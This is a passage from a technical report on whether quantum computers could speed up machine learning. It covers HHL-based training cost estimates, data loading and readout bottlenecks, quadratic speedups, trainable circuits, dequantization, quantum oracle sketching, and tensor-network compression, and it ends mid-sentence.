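The next stage, Carleman linearization, treats each power of u as a separate variable. If v stands for u², the update becomes f₀ + (1 + f₁)u + f₂v, which is linear. But v needs its own update rule, and squaring the right-hand side produces terms in u³ and u⁴. Those need rules too, which bring in higher powers, so the method drops every power above some order K. With many weights, the variables also include products of different weights. At K = 3, the linearized system for a network with d weights has d + d² + d³ variables.

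Finally, they combine all the training steps into one system of linear equations, Ax = b. The unknown x contains every variable at every step, and each equation links the variables at one step to those at the step before. Solving the system once gives the whole course of training. A network with 1,000 weights trained for 100 steps needs about 10¹¹ equations. GPT-3, which has on the order of 10¹¹ weights, would need about 10³⁵. No classical computer could store that solution, but 117 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold it.

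Dropping the higher powers introduces an error at every step. The errors stay small only if training is dissipative, meaning each step shrinks the errors left by earlier steps. This roughly requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. The loss of a real network is flat in many directions and curves downwards in some.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating the training of ResNet, an image-recognition network, on classical computers. They took a trained version with 7 million weights, kept the largest 10% and continued training. The estimated error fell while the upward-curving directions dominated, then grew exponentially once the downward-curving directions did. They therefore propose reading out and reloading the weights every 100 steps, which resets the error. Accuracy dropped after each readout and recovered with more training. For a larger network, with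 103 million weights, they examined only the curvature at the start.

### How the HHL algorithm solves the equations

The last step uses a variant of HHL, the algorithm that Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd introduced in *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008). HHL solves Ax = b by splitting b into eigenvectors of the matrix A, which are vectors that A only stretches or shrinks. It then divides each part by its eigenvalue, the factor by which A stretches or shrinks it. For example, if b is an equal mixture of two eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, the solution contains ten times as much of the second.

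HHL does this in four steps:

1. It prepares a quantum state whose N amplitudes are the entries of b. This takes log₂N qubits.
2. It lets the state evolve under A for a superposition of different times. Each eigenvector accumulates a phase at a rate set by its eigenvalue, and a procedure called phase estimation converts these phases into eigenvalues written in a second set of qubits.
3. It rotates an extra qubit by an angle that depends on the eigenvalue λ, so that the amplitude for finding this qubit in state 1 is proportional to 1/λ.
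4. It reverses step 2 and measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the remaining qubits are proportional to the solution x. If it is 0, the attempt has failed.

The running time grows roughly as

log(N) × s² × κ² / ε.

N is the number of equations, s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, and ε is the permitted error. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ignoring signs. A large κ slows the algorithm because it has to distinguish very small eigenvalues and because step 4 fails more often. For comparison, the conjugate gradient method, a standard classical solver, takes time of about N × s × √κ × log(1/ε) when all the eigenvalues are positive. Otherwise, κ replaces √κ in that formula.

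Later work improved everything except the dependence on N, which was already logarithmic. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) replaced 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε). Other researchers improved the scaling to κ log(1/ε) for a fixed s. *An Optimal Quantum Linear Systems Algorithm* (Bravo-Prieto, Harrow and Kothari, 2026) gave an algorithm that needs only κ√s log(1/ε) queries to the matrix and proved that no quantum algorithm can do better in general. Classical solvers can scale with √κ, so the quantum advantage comes entirely from the dependence on N.

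The HHL algorithm outputs a quantum state with the solution in its amplitudes, not a list of numbers. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) therefore describe it as solving the equations "in a rather weak sense". Reading the weights out of that state takes further work, as does loading the equations into the quantum computer.

### Loading the data

A computer that has to read N numbers needs at least N steps, even if solving the problem afterwards takes only log N. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field by Ji, Chen and colleagues, notes that proposals based on quantum linear algebra typically make strong assumptions about access to the input. HHL assumes that a subroutine can supply the nonzero entries of any row of the matrix, for many rows in superposition. This takes little computation if a short formula generates the entries, but in training the entries are derivatives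 of the loss, so they depend on the training data.

The usual proposal is quantum random access memory (QRAM). Reading ordinary memory takes little energy because idle cells need very little, but a QRAM query in superposition can involve every cell at once. *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* (2025) explains that if the memory needs error correction, its control hardware has to keep checking all N cells, so the energy per query grows in proportion to N.

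Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, call such a memory active and point out that its control hardware could instead run a huge parallel classical computer. They prove that, compared with that computer, quantum linear algebra loses most of its theoretical advantage. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of ways to encode data, extends the conclusion to database search. A passive memory, which needs far less energy per query, would avoid the problem, but Jaques and Rattew thought existing proposals were unlikely to produce one that needed few resources and could scale.

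*Scalable Passive QRAM* (2026) describes a theoretical design in which the energy per query grows only with log N. If it works, the design would remove the main argument against QRAM. Someone would still have to write the data into the memory first, and the memory would have to exchange data with an error-corrected processor.

Even without QRAM, a quantum computer takes in data slowly. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) considers a hypothetical machine with 10,000 logical qubits that can all operate at once, and assumes it needs one gate to read each bit of input. The machine would read 1 gigabit a second, compared with 10,000 gigabits a second for an Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020.

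Liu and colleagues avoid QRAM by assuming that only r of the initial weights are nonzero. Loading these takes a circuit whose length grows with r log d. They also assume that each weight's update has only a few terms, so the matrix has few nonzero entries. Wolf and colleagues point out that removing weights from a network does not guarantee a quick way to calculate the remaining entries.

### Reading out the weights

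Measuring the solution state gives only the position of one entry of x, with larger entries more likely to appear. Learning the size of the entries takes many measurements, and each one needs a new run of the algorithm. Harrow and colleagues said from the start that reading all N entries would take at least N runs. They recommended their method for cases where a summary of the solution, such as a weighted average, is enough, but a developer who wants to use a trained network needs the weights themselves.

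Even the best possible procedure needs about d/ε² runs to read d weights with error ε. At ε = 0.01, reading a million weights would take 10¹⁰ runs. The total time is then proportional to d, as in ordinary gradient descent, so reading out every weight cancels the speedup.

Liu and colleagues instead read only the r largest weights and set the others to zero. They first measure repeatedly until each of the r weights has appeared, which takes about r ln r runs. They then determine the weights' values and signs, which takes about r³/ε² runs. For 100 weights at ε = 0.01, the first stage takes about 460 runs and the second about 10¹⁰.

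### What the whole procedure would cost

A quantum method that scales better than the best classical method is still slower on small problems, because each of its operations takes longer. The crossover point is the problem size at which the quantum method becomes faster. Wolf and colleagues, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich and two universities there, calculated this point for ResNet, with 100 training steps, batches of 2,048 images, K = 3 and ε = 0.01. They assumed that training is fully dissipative, which limits κ to 202. With 100 nonzero weights, a row of the matrix has about 30,000 nonzero entries.

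For the solver, they used a gate count from Tu, Dubynskyi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms*:

T gates ≈ 32 × (κ²s/ε²) × (18 log₂N + 645).

For a network of 1,000 weights, this comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ gates, five billion times as many as IBM plans for its Starling machine in 2029. Wolf and colleagues assumed that each gate takes 10 nanoseconds and that the classical computer performs 10⁹ operations a second. They then made three comparisons, each including more of the procedure than the last.

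| What the comparison includes | Quantum time grows as | Classical time grows as | Crossover size | Time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, against a classical solver | r² log d | r²d³ | about 10³ weights | about 10⁹ seconds (30 years) |
| Solver with loading and readout, against a classical solver | r⁵ log d | r²d³ | about 10⁶ weights | about 10¹⁹ seconds (300 billion years) |
| Full training, against ordinary gradient descent | d + r⁵ log d | d | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ weights | more than 10¹⁹ seconds |

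The first crossover looks encouraging only because the classical baseline is weak. It applies the conjugate gradient method to the same enlarged system of 10¹¹ equations, which no one would use to train a network classically. By the same cost formulas, ordinary gradient descent would train 1,000 weights for 100 steps in about three minutes on the same slow classical computer.

Nearly all of the increase in the second comparison comes from readout, which requires 10 billion runs. Loading adds only about 0.1% to each run, because Wolf and colleagues count each query to the matrix as a single T gate. This assumption is very generous for a subroutine that has to supply derivatives of a neural network's loss.

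In the third comparison, the quantum part takes about 2 × 10²⁰ seconds, over 400 times the age of the universe, almost regardless of the network's size. Ordinary gradient descent takes 0.18 seconds per weight for the 100 steps, so it would take as long only on a network of about 10²¹ weights. The largest published models have on the order of 10¹² weights. Gradient descent also returns every weight, while the quantum method returns only 100.

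Keeping more weights makes a crossover harder to reach. Wolf and colleagues found that the full method reaches one only if r, the number of weights kept, grows more slowly than the fifth root of d, the total number of weights. For a trillion weights, the fifth root is about 250. When r was 10% of d, they found no crossover in the second or third comparison. Liu and colleagues kept 10% of the weights in their own test, or 700,000 weights, for which the readout scheme would need about 3 × 10²¹ runs.

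### Testing the assumptions in both directions

Several of these assumptions are unrealistic, but some favour the quantum computer and others the classical one. Their effects are easy to estimate because the quantum time in the third comparison hardly depends on d, so the crossover size is roughly proportional to that time and to the speed of the classical computer.

The comparison assumes a classical computer that is far too slow. An Nvidia H100 is about a million times faster, which raises the crossover from 10²¹ weights to about 10²⁷. The time at the crossover stays at roughly 10²⁰ seconds because the quantum part takes that long.

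Superconducting quantum computers will probably need about 20 microseconds for a logical operation, 2,000 times the 10 nanoseconds that the estimate assumes. The estimate also leaves out the work of preparing magic states, failed attempts in step 4 of the HHL algorithm, and measurements that return variables from the wrong training step.

On the other hand, Wolf and colleagues chose an inefficient solver because it was the only one with a published estimate for error-corrected hardware. The computation it requires grows with κ²/ε², compared with κ log(1/ε) for the solver that Liu and colleagues invoke. At κ = 202 and ε = 0.01, the first expression is about 4 × 10⁸ and the second is about 930.

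The constants in front of these expressions offset part of the difference. The constant is about 32 for the solver used in the estimate and 2,305 for the better solver. The second figure is a proven constant, which *The discrete adiabatic quantum linear system solver has lower constant factors* (2023) describes as suitable only for a rough estimate. With these constants, and assuming that each step uses the same number of gates, the better solver would be about 6,000 times faster. *Constant Factor Analysis of Optimal Quantum Linear Solvers in Practice* (2026) reports that the proven constant leaves room for significant improvement. If the true constant were close to 1, the better solver would be about 14 million times faster.

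Readout could also improve. If the theoretical minimum of r/ε² runs were achievable for the 100 largest weights, readout would take a million runs instead of 10 billion.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the crossover size |
|---|---|
| One modern AI chip as the classical computer | 1,000,000 times larger |
| 20 microseconds per logical gate | 2,000 times larger |
| Better solver, with its proven constant | 6,000 times smaller |
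| Fewest possible readout runs | 10,000 times smaller |

Together these changes move the crossover from 10²¹ to about 3 × 10²² weights. If the solver's constant were also close to 1 and the improved dependence on s carried over in full, the crossover would fall to around 10¹⁷. That is still 100,000 times the size of a trillion-weight model, and it assumes the classical computer uses only one chip.

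Developers train on thousands of chips. Wolf and colleagues mention the language model LLaMA-65B, which took 21 days on 2,048 A100s. The readout runs are independent, so many quantum computers could share them too. The comparison would stay about the same if the number of quantum computers equaled the number of chips. But finishing the quantum part of the original estimate within a year would take about six trillion quantum computers.

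### Why the speed-up cannot exceed 100

For a large enough network, the quantum method eventually wins, but by a limited amount. Before each set of 100 steps, a classical computer has to calculate a gradient to build the matrix. Let G be the time this takes and Q the time the quantum computer needs. Ordinary gradient descent calculates 100 gradients in the same period, so the speed-up is

100G / (G + Q).

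The speed-up is always below 100, but it approaches 100 for extremely large networks because G grows with network size while Q barely changes. Under the original assumptions, it reaches 50 at about 10²³ weights, where G equals Q. Wolf and colleagues suggest that networks just beyond the crossover could save "a few orders of magnitude" in time, but their formulas limit the saving to a factor of 100.

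Even this limit is optimistic, because the estimate includes only the cost of the first derivatives of the loss, and the matrix also contains second and third derivatives.

More steps between readouts would raise the limit. However, the condition number grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the time per run grows at least as fast. For the solver used in this estimate, it grows with the square of the number of steps. The truncation error also builds up over more steps, which is why Liu and colleagues chose 100.

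The gradient would be unnecessary if a compact rule could generate the matrix entries on demand. Such a rule is plausible for some physical systems, in which each variable interacts with only a few neighbours, but Wolf and colleagues know of none for ordinary dense neural networks.

### Quadratic speed-ups

A second family of quantum methods offers smaller speedups but applies to many more problems. These methods are modeled on Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities for the one that passes a test. A classical computer needs about N/2 tests on average. The quantum algorithm begins with equal amplitudes for all N possibilities. Each round flips the sign of the correct possibility's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the correct one larger. After about 0.8√N rounds, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer. For a million possibilities,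 that means about 785 tests instead of 500,000.

Related methods offer the same square-root saving in optimisation, estimating averages from random samples and several kinds of machine learning. However, the saving begins only past the crossover, and *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) showed that the crossover is far away.

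Suppose a quantum algorithm makes M calls to some test, each taking time t_Q, and a classical one makes M² calls, each taking t_C. The two take equally long when M = t_Q/t_C, and the time at that point is

t_Q² / t_C.

The time a quantum computer needs to break even with an ordinary one therefore grows with the square of the time each error-corrected gate takes. Babbush and colleagues assumed that a Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds on a superconducting machine, mostly to prepare its magic state. A very simple test with 100 such gates then takes 17 milliseconds, while an ordinary processor core needs at most 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer breaks even after about 520,000 calls to the test, or 2.4 hours.

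This comparison uses a single classical core. Searches of this kind divide easily among processors, so 3,000 cores finish 3,000 times faster, and the break-even time rises to almost a year. Dividing the search among quantum computers helps less. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the possibilities, each needs a tenth as many rounds, so the search runs only ten times faster.

Babbush and colleagues also examined simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, on a problem with 512 variables. The quantum step takes 440 milliseconds and the classical one 7 nanoseconds. The break-even time is 320 days against one core and 880 years against 1,000 cores. Gates ten times faster would cut the 1,000-core figure to 8.8 years. Gates a thousand times faster would cut it to 7.7 hours, but the team says this would probably require a major breakthrough.

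Hoefler and colleagues asked how complicated the test could be if a quantum computer had to break even with a classical one within about two weeks. Their hypothetical quantum computer performs 10,500 multiplications a second at 16-bit precision, while an Nvidia A100 GPU performs 195 trillion. To break even with a special-purpose chip of similar size, a quantum computer with a quadratic speed-up could use at most 68 elementary logical operations per test, or a fifth of one multiplication. Running ResNet on a single image takes about two billion operations. They conclude that many current quantum approaches to training, which offer only quadratic speed-ups, will not beat classical computers in the foreseeable future.

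Larger speed-ups would make the break-even time much shorter. If the classical computer needed M⁴ calls instead of M², the break-even time for the annealing problem would be under five hours, even against a million cores. Few algorithms with such speed-ups are known, and Babbush and colleagues don't expect one for annealing. Hoefler and colleagues think the best candidates are problems with an exponential speed-up and very little input data, above all the simulation of molecules and materials.

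## Quantum machine learning beyond faster training

Quantum computers might help machine learning in ways other than training ordinary neural networks faster. They could run a different kind of model, learn from a large dataset with very little memory, or learn from data that are themselves quantum states. Developers can also borrow methods from quantum physics and run them on ordinary chips. According to the OECD's *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, experts don't expect widespread commercial use of quantum machine learning within the next decade, partly because loading data and reading out results are slow. Gains over good classical algorithms are also hard to demonstrate, and nobody yet knows exactly what hardware the methods would need.

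### Trainable quantum circuits

A trainable quantum circuit has gates with adjustable angles, which play the role of the weights in a neural network. *Prospects for quantum advantage in machine learning from the representability of functions* (Masot-Llima, Gil-Fuster and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The qubits start in a simple state, such as all zeros. Layers of gates that depend on the input x then alternate with layers that depend on the adjustable angles θ. The machine then measures something simple, such as whether one qubit is 0 or 1. The model's output is the average result over many runs. An ordinary computer compares this output with the training labels and adjusts the angles.

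The smallest example has one qubit and two rotations, one by an angle x taken from the data and one by an adjustable angle θ. If a measured 0 counts as +1 and a measured 1 as −1, the average output is

f(x) = cos(x + θ).

Training shifts this wave left or right until it fits the data. Larger circuits combine many waves and can represent far more complicated functions.

The ordinary computer needs the gradient of the loss to improve the angles. In a large circuit with random starting angles, the state usually spreads over so many of its 2ⁿ amplitudes that almost any setting gives nearly the same average. The loss therefore flattens exponentially with the number of qubits, a problem researchers call a barren plateau.

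An average over R runs has a random error of about 1/√R, so detecting a gradient of size g takes about 1/g² runs. If the gradient halves with each added qubit, that means about 10¹² runs per angle with 20 qubits and 10³⁰ with 50. Shallow or highly structured circuits can avoid the plateau, but *Benchmarking Quantum and Classical Machine Learning Models on Oncological Data* (Leither, Lubinski and colleagues, 2026) points out that such circuits also have less potential to outperform classical models.

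### How classical algorithms caught up

Several claimed quantum advantages have disappeared because someone found a classical method that does about as well. Researchers call this dequantization.

The best-known case concerns recommendation systems, which use a large table of customers and products to predict what a customer will like. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm whose running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, which made it exponentially faster than any classical method then known. The algorithm assumed that the data were already in a special memory structure, from which a quantum computer could quickly load any row as a quantum state.

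In 2018 Ewin Tang realised that the same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, with larger entries more likely. A few broad patterns of taste explain most of a recommendation table, so a small sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough for good recommendations. The running time of Tang's classical algorithm also grows with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, so the exponential advantage disappeared. Tang's approach works only when a few patterns dominate the data and does not match every quantum algorithm. Fleur, Propp and Feld (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning*, conclude from the wider literature that quantum machine learning gives no exponential advantage in general but can still help with certain problems.

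Trainable circuits have met similar challenges. Masot-Llima and colleagues distinguish two ways to replace them. One is to simulate the circuit, if it is simple enough. When all the gates are easy to simulate except for t T gates, a standard method takes time proportional to 4ᵗ, a factor of about a million for 10 T gates and 10³⁰ for 50. Shallow circuits in which only neighbouring qubits interact are also easy to simulate, because they create little entanglement. A tensor network, which stores a large array of numbers as a set of small linked tables, can hold their whole state.

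The other way is to train a classical surrogate, a model that includes every function the circuit could learn. The one-qubit circuit shows how this works. Since

cos(x + θ) = cos θ cos x − sin θ sin x,

every function it can produce has the form a cos x + b sin x. An ordinary computer can fit a and b directly and never has to simulate a qubit. This stops working when a circuit combines exponentially many waves with no compact description. To offer an advantage, a trainable circuit therefore has to be too complicated for both methods and still have gradients large enough to measure.

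### A test on cancer data

In August 2026 Leither and colleagues at the software company Cascade Quantum tested trainable circuits on seven cancer datasets from earlier studies of quantum machine learning. One dataset contains measurements of breast tumour cells, three contain measurements of gene activity, and three contain medical images. The team compressed each record into a short string of bits and trained quantum models with four to ten qubits on the strings. They trained the four-qubit model first and started each larger model from the trained angles of the previous one, which avoided the barren plateau. For comparison, they used an automated search to design a classical neural network for each dataset.

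Every quantum model in the analysis fitted its training data perfectly. On new data, the quantum and classical models had similar accuracy, and most differences were not statistically significant.

The team also calculated how many qubits each dataset would need so that no two records with different labels shared the same string. Ordinary computers struggle to simulate more than about 50 qubits, so a dataset that needs fewer is a poor candidate for a quantum advantage. The breast cell data needed about 15 and the gene data 16 to 21. The image datasets needed 27 to 66. The highest figure, for breast ultrasound images, fell to 27 when the team first passed the images through an existing neural network. The team found no strong evidence of a potential quantum advantage in any of the seven datasets.

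Cascade Quantum develops commercial software for quantum machine learning, so it had little reason to want this result. But the test was narrow. An ordinary computer simulated all the quantum models without noise, so they could have shown better accuracy but not greater speed. The gene datasets contained between 260 and 671 samples, probably too few to reveal the complexity that might favour a quantum model. The results therefore weaken claims based on these popular benchmarks but provide little evidence about circuits with 50 or more qubits.

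### How quantum oracle sketching works

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a different use of quantum computers. Many quantum algorithms need a quantum oracle, an operation that looks up all the data in superposition. The paper's method, quantum oracle sketching, builds an approximate oracle without QRAM from a stream of ordinary samples, discarding each sample after using it.

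In the simplest case, a table assigns each of N items a value f(x) of 0 or 1. The oracle has to reverse the sign of the amplitude of every item whose value is 1. An amplitude behaves like an arrow that can turn, and half a turn reverses its sign.

1. The machine holds the items in superposition across log₂N qubits, with one amplitude for each.
2. A randomly chosen item x arrives together with its value f(x).
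3. If the value is 1, the machine turns the amplitude of that item by a small angle, πN/M, where M is the total number of samples it will use. All other amplitudes stay as they are.
4. The machine discards the sample and takes the next.
5. After M samples, each item has arrived about M/N times. Every amplitude whose item has the value 1 has therefore turned by about π, or half a turn.

With four items and 400 samples, each sample turns an amplitude by 1.8 degrees. An item's amplitude turns by exactly 180 degrees if the item arrives 100 times, and by 198 degrees if it arrives 110 times. The typical deviation is about 16 degrees. With 40,000 samples, it falls to 1.6 degrees.

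In general, the typical deviation is about π√(N/M). Rotations go too far about as often as they fall short, and the two mostly cancel on average. The oracle's error therefore grows with the square of the deviation, in proportion to N/M. Random operations on a quantum computer usually build up a much larger error, proportional to N²/M, which would eliminate any advantage. Sketching avoids this because rotations for different items act on separate amplitudes.

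One query with an error of ε therefore takes about N/ε samples. An algorithm that makes Q queries must limit the error of each one to ε/Q, so each query takes NQ/ε samples, and every query needs a fresh set. The total is

M = Θ(NQ²/ε),

where Θ means "grows in proportion to". Zhao and colleagues proved that this dependence on Q is the best possible.

For a billion items, 10 queries and a total error of 0.1, the formula gives 10⁹ × 10² / 0.1 = 10¹² samples, ignoring the constant of proportionality. The machine needs 12 days if each sample takes a microsecond, and 32 years if each takes a millisecond.

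A microsecond is very optimistic for an error-corrected machine. Picking out one item among a billion means checking 30 qubits, which takes about 30 Toffoli gates. At the 170 microseconds per gate that Babbush and colleagues assumed for superconducting hardware, a sample takes about 5 milliseconds and the whole stream about 160 years. Processing the stream would also use roughly 3 × 10¹³ Toffoli gates, 300,000 times as many gates as IBM plans for Starling. The order of the rotations does not matter, so a machine could apply many at once. Zhao and colleagues think this could shorten the running time dramatically, but they leave a detailed design to future work.

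### Why a classical computer needs more memory

The proven advantage is in memory. To establish it, Zhao and colleagues constructed a task in which the useful information is scattered across successive blocks of N noisy samples. A classical computer has to remember something from one block and combine it with the next. If its memory holds S bits, it can carry at most S bits across each boundary. A stream of M samples has about M/N boundaries, so the computer can gather at most about S × M/N bits. If the task requires Q_C bits, then

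MS ≥ Ω(NQ_C),

where Ω means "at least in proportion to". Q_C is also the number of queries a classical algorithm would need, while Q is the number for a quantum algorithm. Substituting the number of samples that sketching uses, and treating ε as fixed, gives S ≥ Ω(Q_C/Q²). For a problem called Forrelation, which concerns the relation between one function and the Fourier transform of another, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N. The classical memory must therefore grow almost in proportion to N, while the number of qubits grows only with a power of log N.

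This result doesn't rely on any unproven assumption about computational difficulty, and it holds even if the classical computer has unlimited time to process its samples. Nobody can dequantize it the way Tang dequantized recommendation systems, because no classical algorithm with too little memory can solve every case. But the proof uses specially constructed cases, and a real dataset might be much easier.

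Zhao and colleagues extended the method from simple tables to vectors and matrices, and applied it to systems of linear equations, linear classification and dimension reduction. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds the results and chooses a label based on the sign of the total. Dimension reduction replaces many features with a few combinations that preserve most of the variation. In both cases, the quantum computer prepares a state that encodes the solution. Random measurements of that state provide a compact summary that an ordinary computer can use to process any number of new inputs. This avoids reading out every weight, but it requires inputs with few nonzero features and, for classification, inputs that lie clearly on one side of the boundary between labels.

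A classical computer with enough memory can store the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its running time then grows at a similar rate to the quantum computer's, and that it may be faster in practice because classical gates are faster. In the example with a billion items, the table takes 125 megabytes, which fits on a phone. A classical computer would receive virtually every item after about 2 × 10¹⁰ random samples, one-fiftieth as many as the sketch uses.

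Larger tables make memory more valuable but also make sketching slower. A table with 10¹⁵ items takes 125 terabytes, which a few hard drives can hold. With the same Q and ε, sketching would need 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 32,000 years at a microsecond each.

The method makes more sense for data too large to store. *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao's post on Quantum Frontiers, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces petabytes of data an hour. Researchers may keep only one event in 100,000. The speed of the stream would be a problem, though. At one petabyte an hour, a quantum computer that accepted a sample every microsecond would have to take in about 280 kilobytes per sample.

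Zhao and colleagues also proved an advantage for data that keep changing while the underlying rule stays almost the same. A classical computer with too little memory needs vastly more samples, because the data change before it can learn the rule.

### Estimated savings on real data

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings for two real datasets, one of film reviews and one of gene activity in single blood cells. The tasks were to tell positive reviews from negative ones, tell cell types apart, and reduce the number of features. The quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. Standard classical methods that store the nonzero data needed about a million times as many units of memory, as did quantum methods based on QRAM. Classical methods that process the data as a stream, as the quantum method does, needed about 10,000 times as many.

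The comparison counts each logical qubit and each stored number as one unit of memory. Multiplying 60 by a million gives 60 million numbers, or about 240 megabytes at four bytes each. The quantum computer would therefore replace classical memory equal to a small fraction of a laptop's.

The team predicted the method's accuracy from its mathematical guarantees instead of simulating the 60-qubit circuits. They allowed every method as many samples and as much time as it needed. They compared the method only with general-purpose classical ones, and a classical algorithm designed for film reviews or blood cells might need less memory.

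Physicists have demonstrated a much smaller memory advantage on real hardware, for a different task. According to Gizmodo, a team led by Scott Aaronson found that 12 qubits could solve a problem for which the most efficient classical computer would need 330 bits.

Zhao claims in his post that 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, though he adds that this would also require a universe-scale dataset and processing time. Similar comparisons were made before the method existed. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported an estimate by Seth Lloyd, a co-inventor of HHL, that 300 qubits could hold all the classical information in the observable universe, and noted that compact storage does not by itself make a computer faster.

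### Who proposed the method, and how others replied

Six of the sketching paper's seven authors work at Google Quantum AI or Oratomic, a company that plans to build quantum computers from neutral atoms. One is Hartmut Neven, who also co-wrote the *Daedalus* essay on quantum AI. Hsin-Yuan Huang and John Preskill belong to the initial team that Oratomic (2026) announced at its launch in March, a week or so before the paper appeared. The company raised $475 million in October (Dotson, 2026, *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+*). Anyone can check the proofs, so these interests matter more for forecasts of when the method will be useful. Huang, Oratomic's chief technology officer, thinks a machine with 60 logical qubits is feasible by the end of the decade, according to Rambler's *Доказаны преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*. Several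 manufacturers' published plans are consistent with his estimate for qubits, but the required number of gates is much harder to achieve.

The most detailed reply is *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) by Stefano Markidis, a computer scientist at KTH in Stockholm. He points out that the quantum state has to survive until the last sample arrives. New samples also have to control a calculation already running, whereas most quantum computers today accept a complete program and return the results afterwards.

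Markidis therefore tested an offline version, in which an ordinary computer counts the samples and writes the circuit in advance. This keeps the mathematics of sketching but loses the proven memory advantage, because the ordinary computer must store both the counts and the circuit. The task was to match each of 32 artificial DNA sequences with another from the same family, using the frequencies of four-letter fragments. In calculations without hardware noise, 8,192 samples, about half the number of fragments in the data, were enough to find the right family 99% of the time. Matching worked with far fewer samples than an accurate oracle requires, so practical applications may need fewer samples than the theory suggests.

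The circuits were still far too long for current hardware. For a smaller problem with nine qubits and 1,024 samples, the direct version needed about a million two-qubit gates, or 1,000 per sample. Combining samples of the same item reduced this to 398,000, 80 times the number of gates that IBM's current Nighthawk processor can run. Markidis assumed a chip whose qubits interact only with their neighbours in a line, so better hardware would shorten the program, as would more efficient circuits.

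In the blog post *Quantum Computers Could Revolutionize AI*, amithagar calls the paper a promissory note for a machine that nobody can build yet, and criticises its extrapolation to larger problems for ignoring an exponential runtime overhead. The running time does grow exponentially with the number of qubits, but only in proportion to the amount of data, as it would for any computer that reads all the data. *On the Optimality and Generalization of Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), a preprint from QDR Labs, also critiques the method but describes the method's theoretical separation between quantum and classical computers as unconditional.

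Rambler also quotes two outside physicists. Adrián Pérez-Salinas of ETH Zurich describes the work as a way to feed data into a quantum computer bit by bit without overloading it. Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University sees uses for it in large experiments such as the Large Hadron Collider, but warns that many AI tasks will stay in conventional data centres.

The method does not cover training language models, and Zhao acknowledges in a post that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for such models. The method would also reduce the memory needed to hold the dataset, which isn't where training uses most of its memory. Developers already read training text from storage in batches instead of keeping it all in their chips' memory. Most of that memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, and sketching offers no way to shrink these for a neural network with many layers.

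### Learning from quantum data

Some experiments, including quantum simulations of materials and those using certain quantum sensors, produce quantum states instead of ordinary data. A laboratory can measure each state immediately and analyse the results on an ordinary computer, or it can process the states on a quantum computer and measure them afterwards. Measuring too early can destroy information that a learning algorithm needs.

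*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examines a task designed to show this effect. Every state has 2ⁿ amplitudes of equal size, some positive and some negative, each labelled by a bit string. A hidden bit string, α, sorts the amplitudes into pairs. The partner of the amplitude labelled y is the one whose label differs from y wherever α contains a 1, and only there. Given a new state, the learner must name one pair and determine whether its two signs agree.

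A quantum computer can first learn α from labelled examples, then run a short circuit that makes the members of each pair interfere. Without noise, it then needs only one copy of the new state to answer correctly. A learner that has to fix its measurements before it knows α cannot target the right pairs, so the number of copies it needs grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

Noise reduces the advantage, but not always by much. The accuracy is (1 + V)/2, where V measures how much of the interference survives. Suppose α contains 40 ones and each of 40 qubits has a 1% chance of a phase error before processing. Then V = 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45, and the accuracy is 72%. At a 5% chance, V falls to 0.9⁴⁰ = 0.015, and the accuracy is barely above the 50% of a random guess. Other types of noise do less damage. For example, if qubits lose energy with a strength of 5%, the accuracy is 68%. Errors in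 the circuit and the final measurement reduce these figures further.

Danaci and colleagues compared the two approaches for three hypothetical devices with realistic error rates. They found that the noisy quantum computer had a clear advantage at 30 to 40 qubits. To match it, a learner that measured first would need months or years of measurements at one per microsecond, even with unlimited classical computing power.

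The team simulated the quantum circuits for up to 22 qubits and extrapolated to larger sizes, but did not run the task on quantum hardware. They call the task "contrived". Other groups have demonstrated related advantages on real machines, including one in a sampling game with up to 55 trapped ions, so an experiment on the learning task looks feasible soon.

This advantage would have little effect on AI progress unless researchers found a useful task with the same structure. Text, images and computer code are ordinary data, which a computer can copy and read repeatedly, so measuring too early is never a problem. The advantage could matter for models that learn physics or chemistry from quantum experiments, but researchers would have to transfer the quantum states from the experiment to the quantum computer without measuring them. The OECD suggests quantum networks could do this for some sensors,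 but such networks are still largely experimental.

### Quantum-inspired compression

Quantum-inspired compression runs entirely on ordinary chips. It stores a language model's weights in less memory by using tensor networks, which physicists developed to represent quantum states with limited entanglement. This works well if the weights are regular enough for a set of small tables to reproduce them closely.

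A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. Since 4,096 = 8⁴, four digits from 0 to 7 are enough to label each row, and four more label each column. The matrix can then become a chain of four tables, each responsible for one row digit and one column digit. Neighbouring tables share an index with χ possible values, which carries information between them. The chain contains

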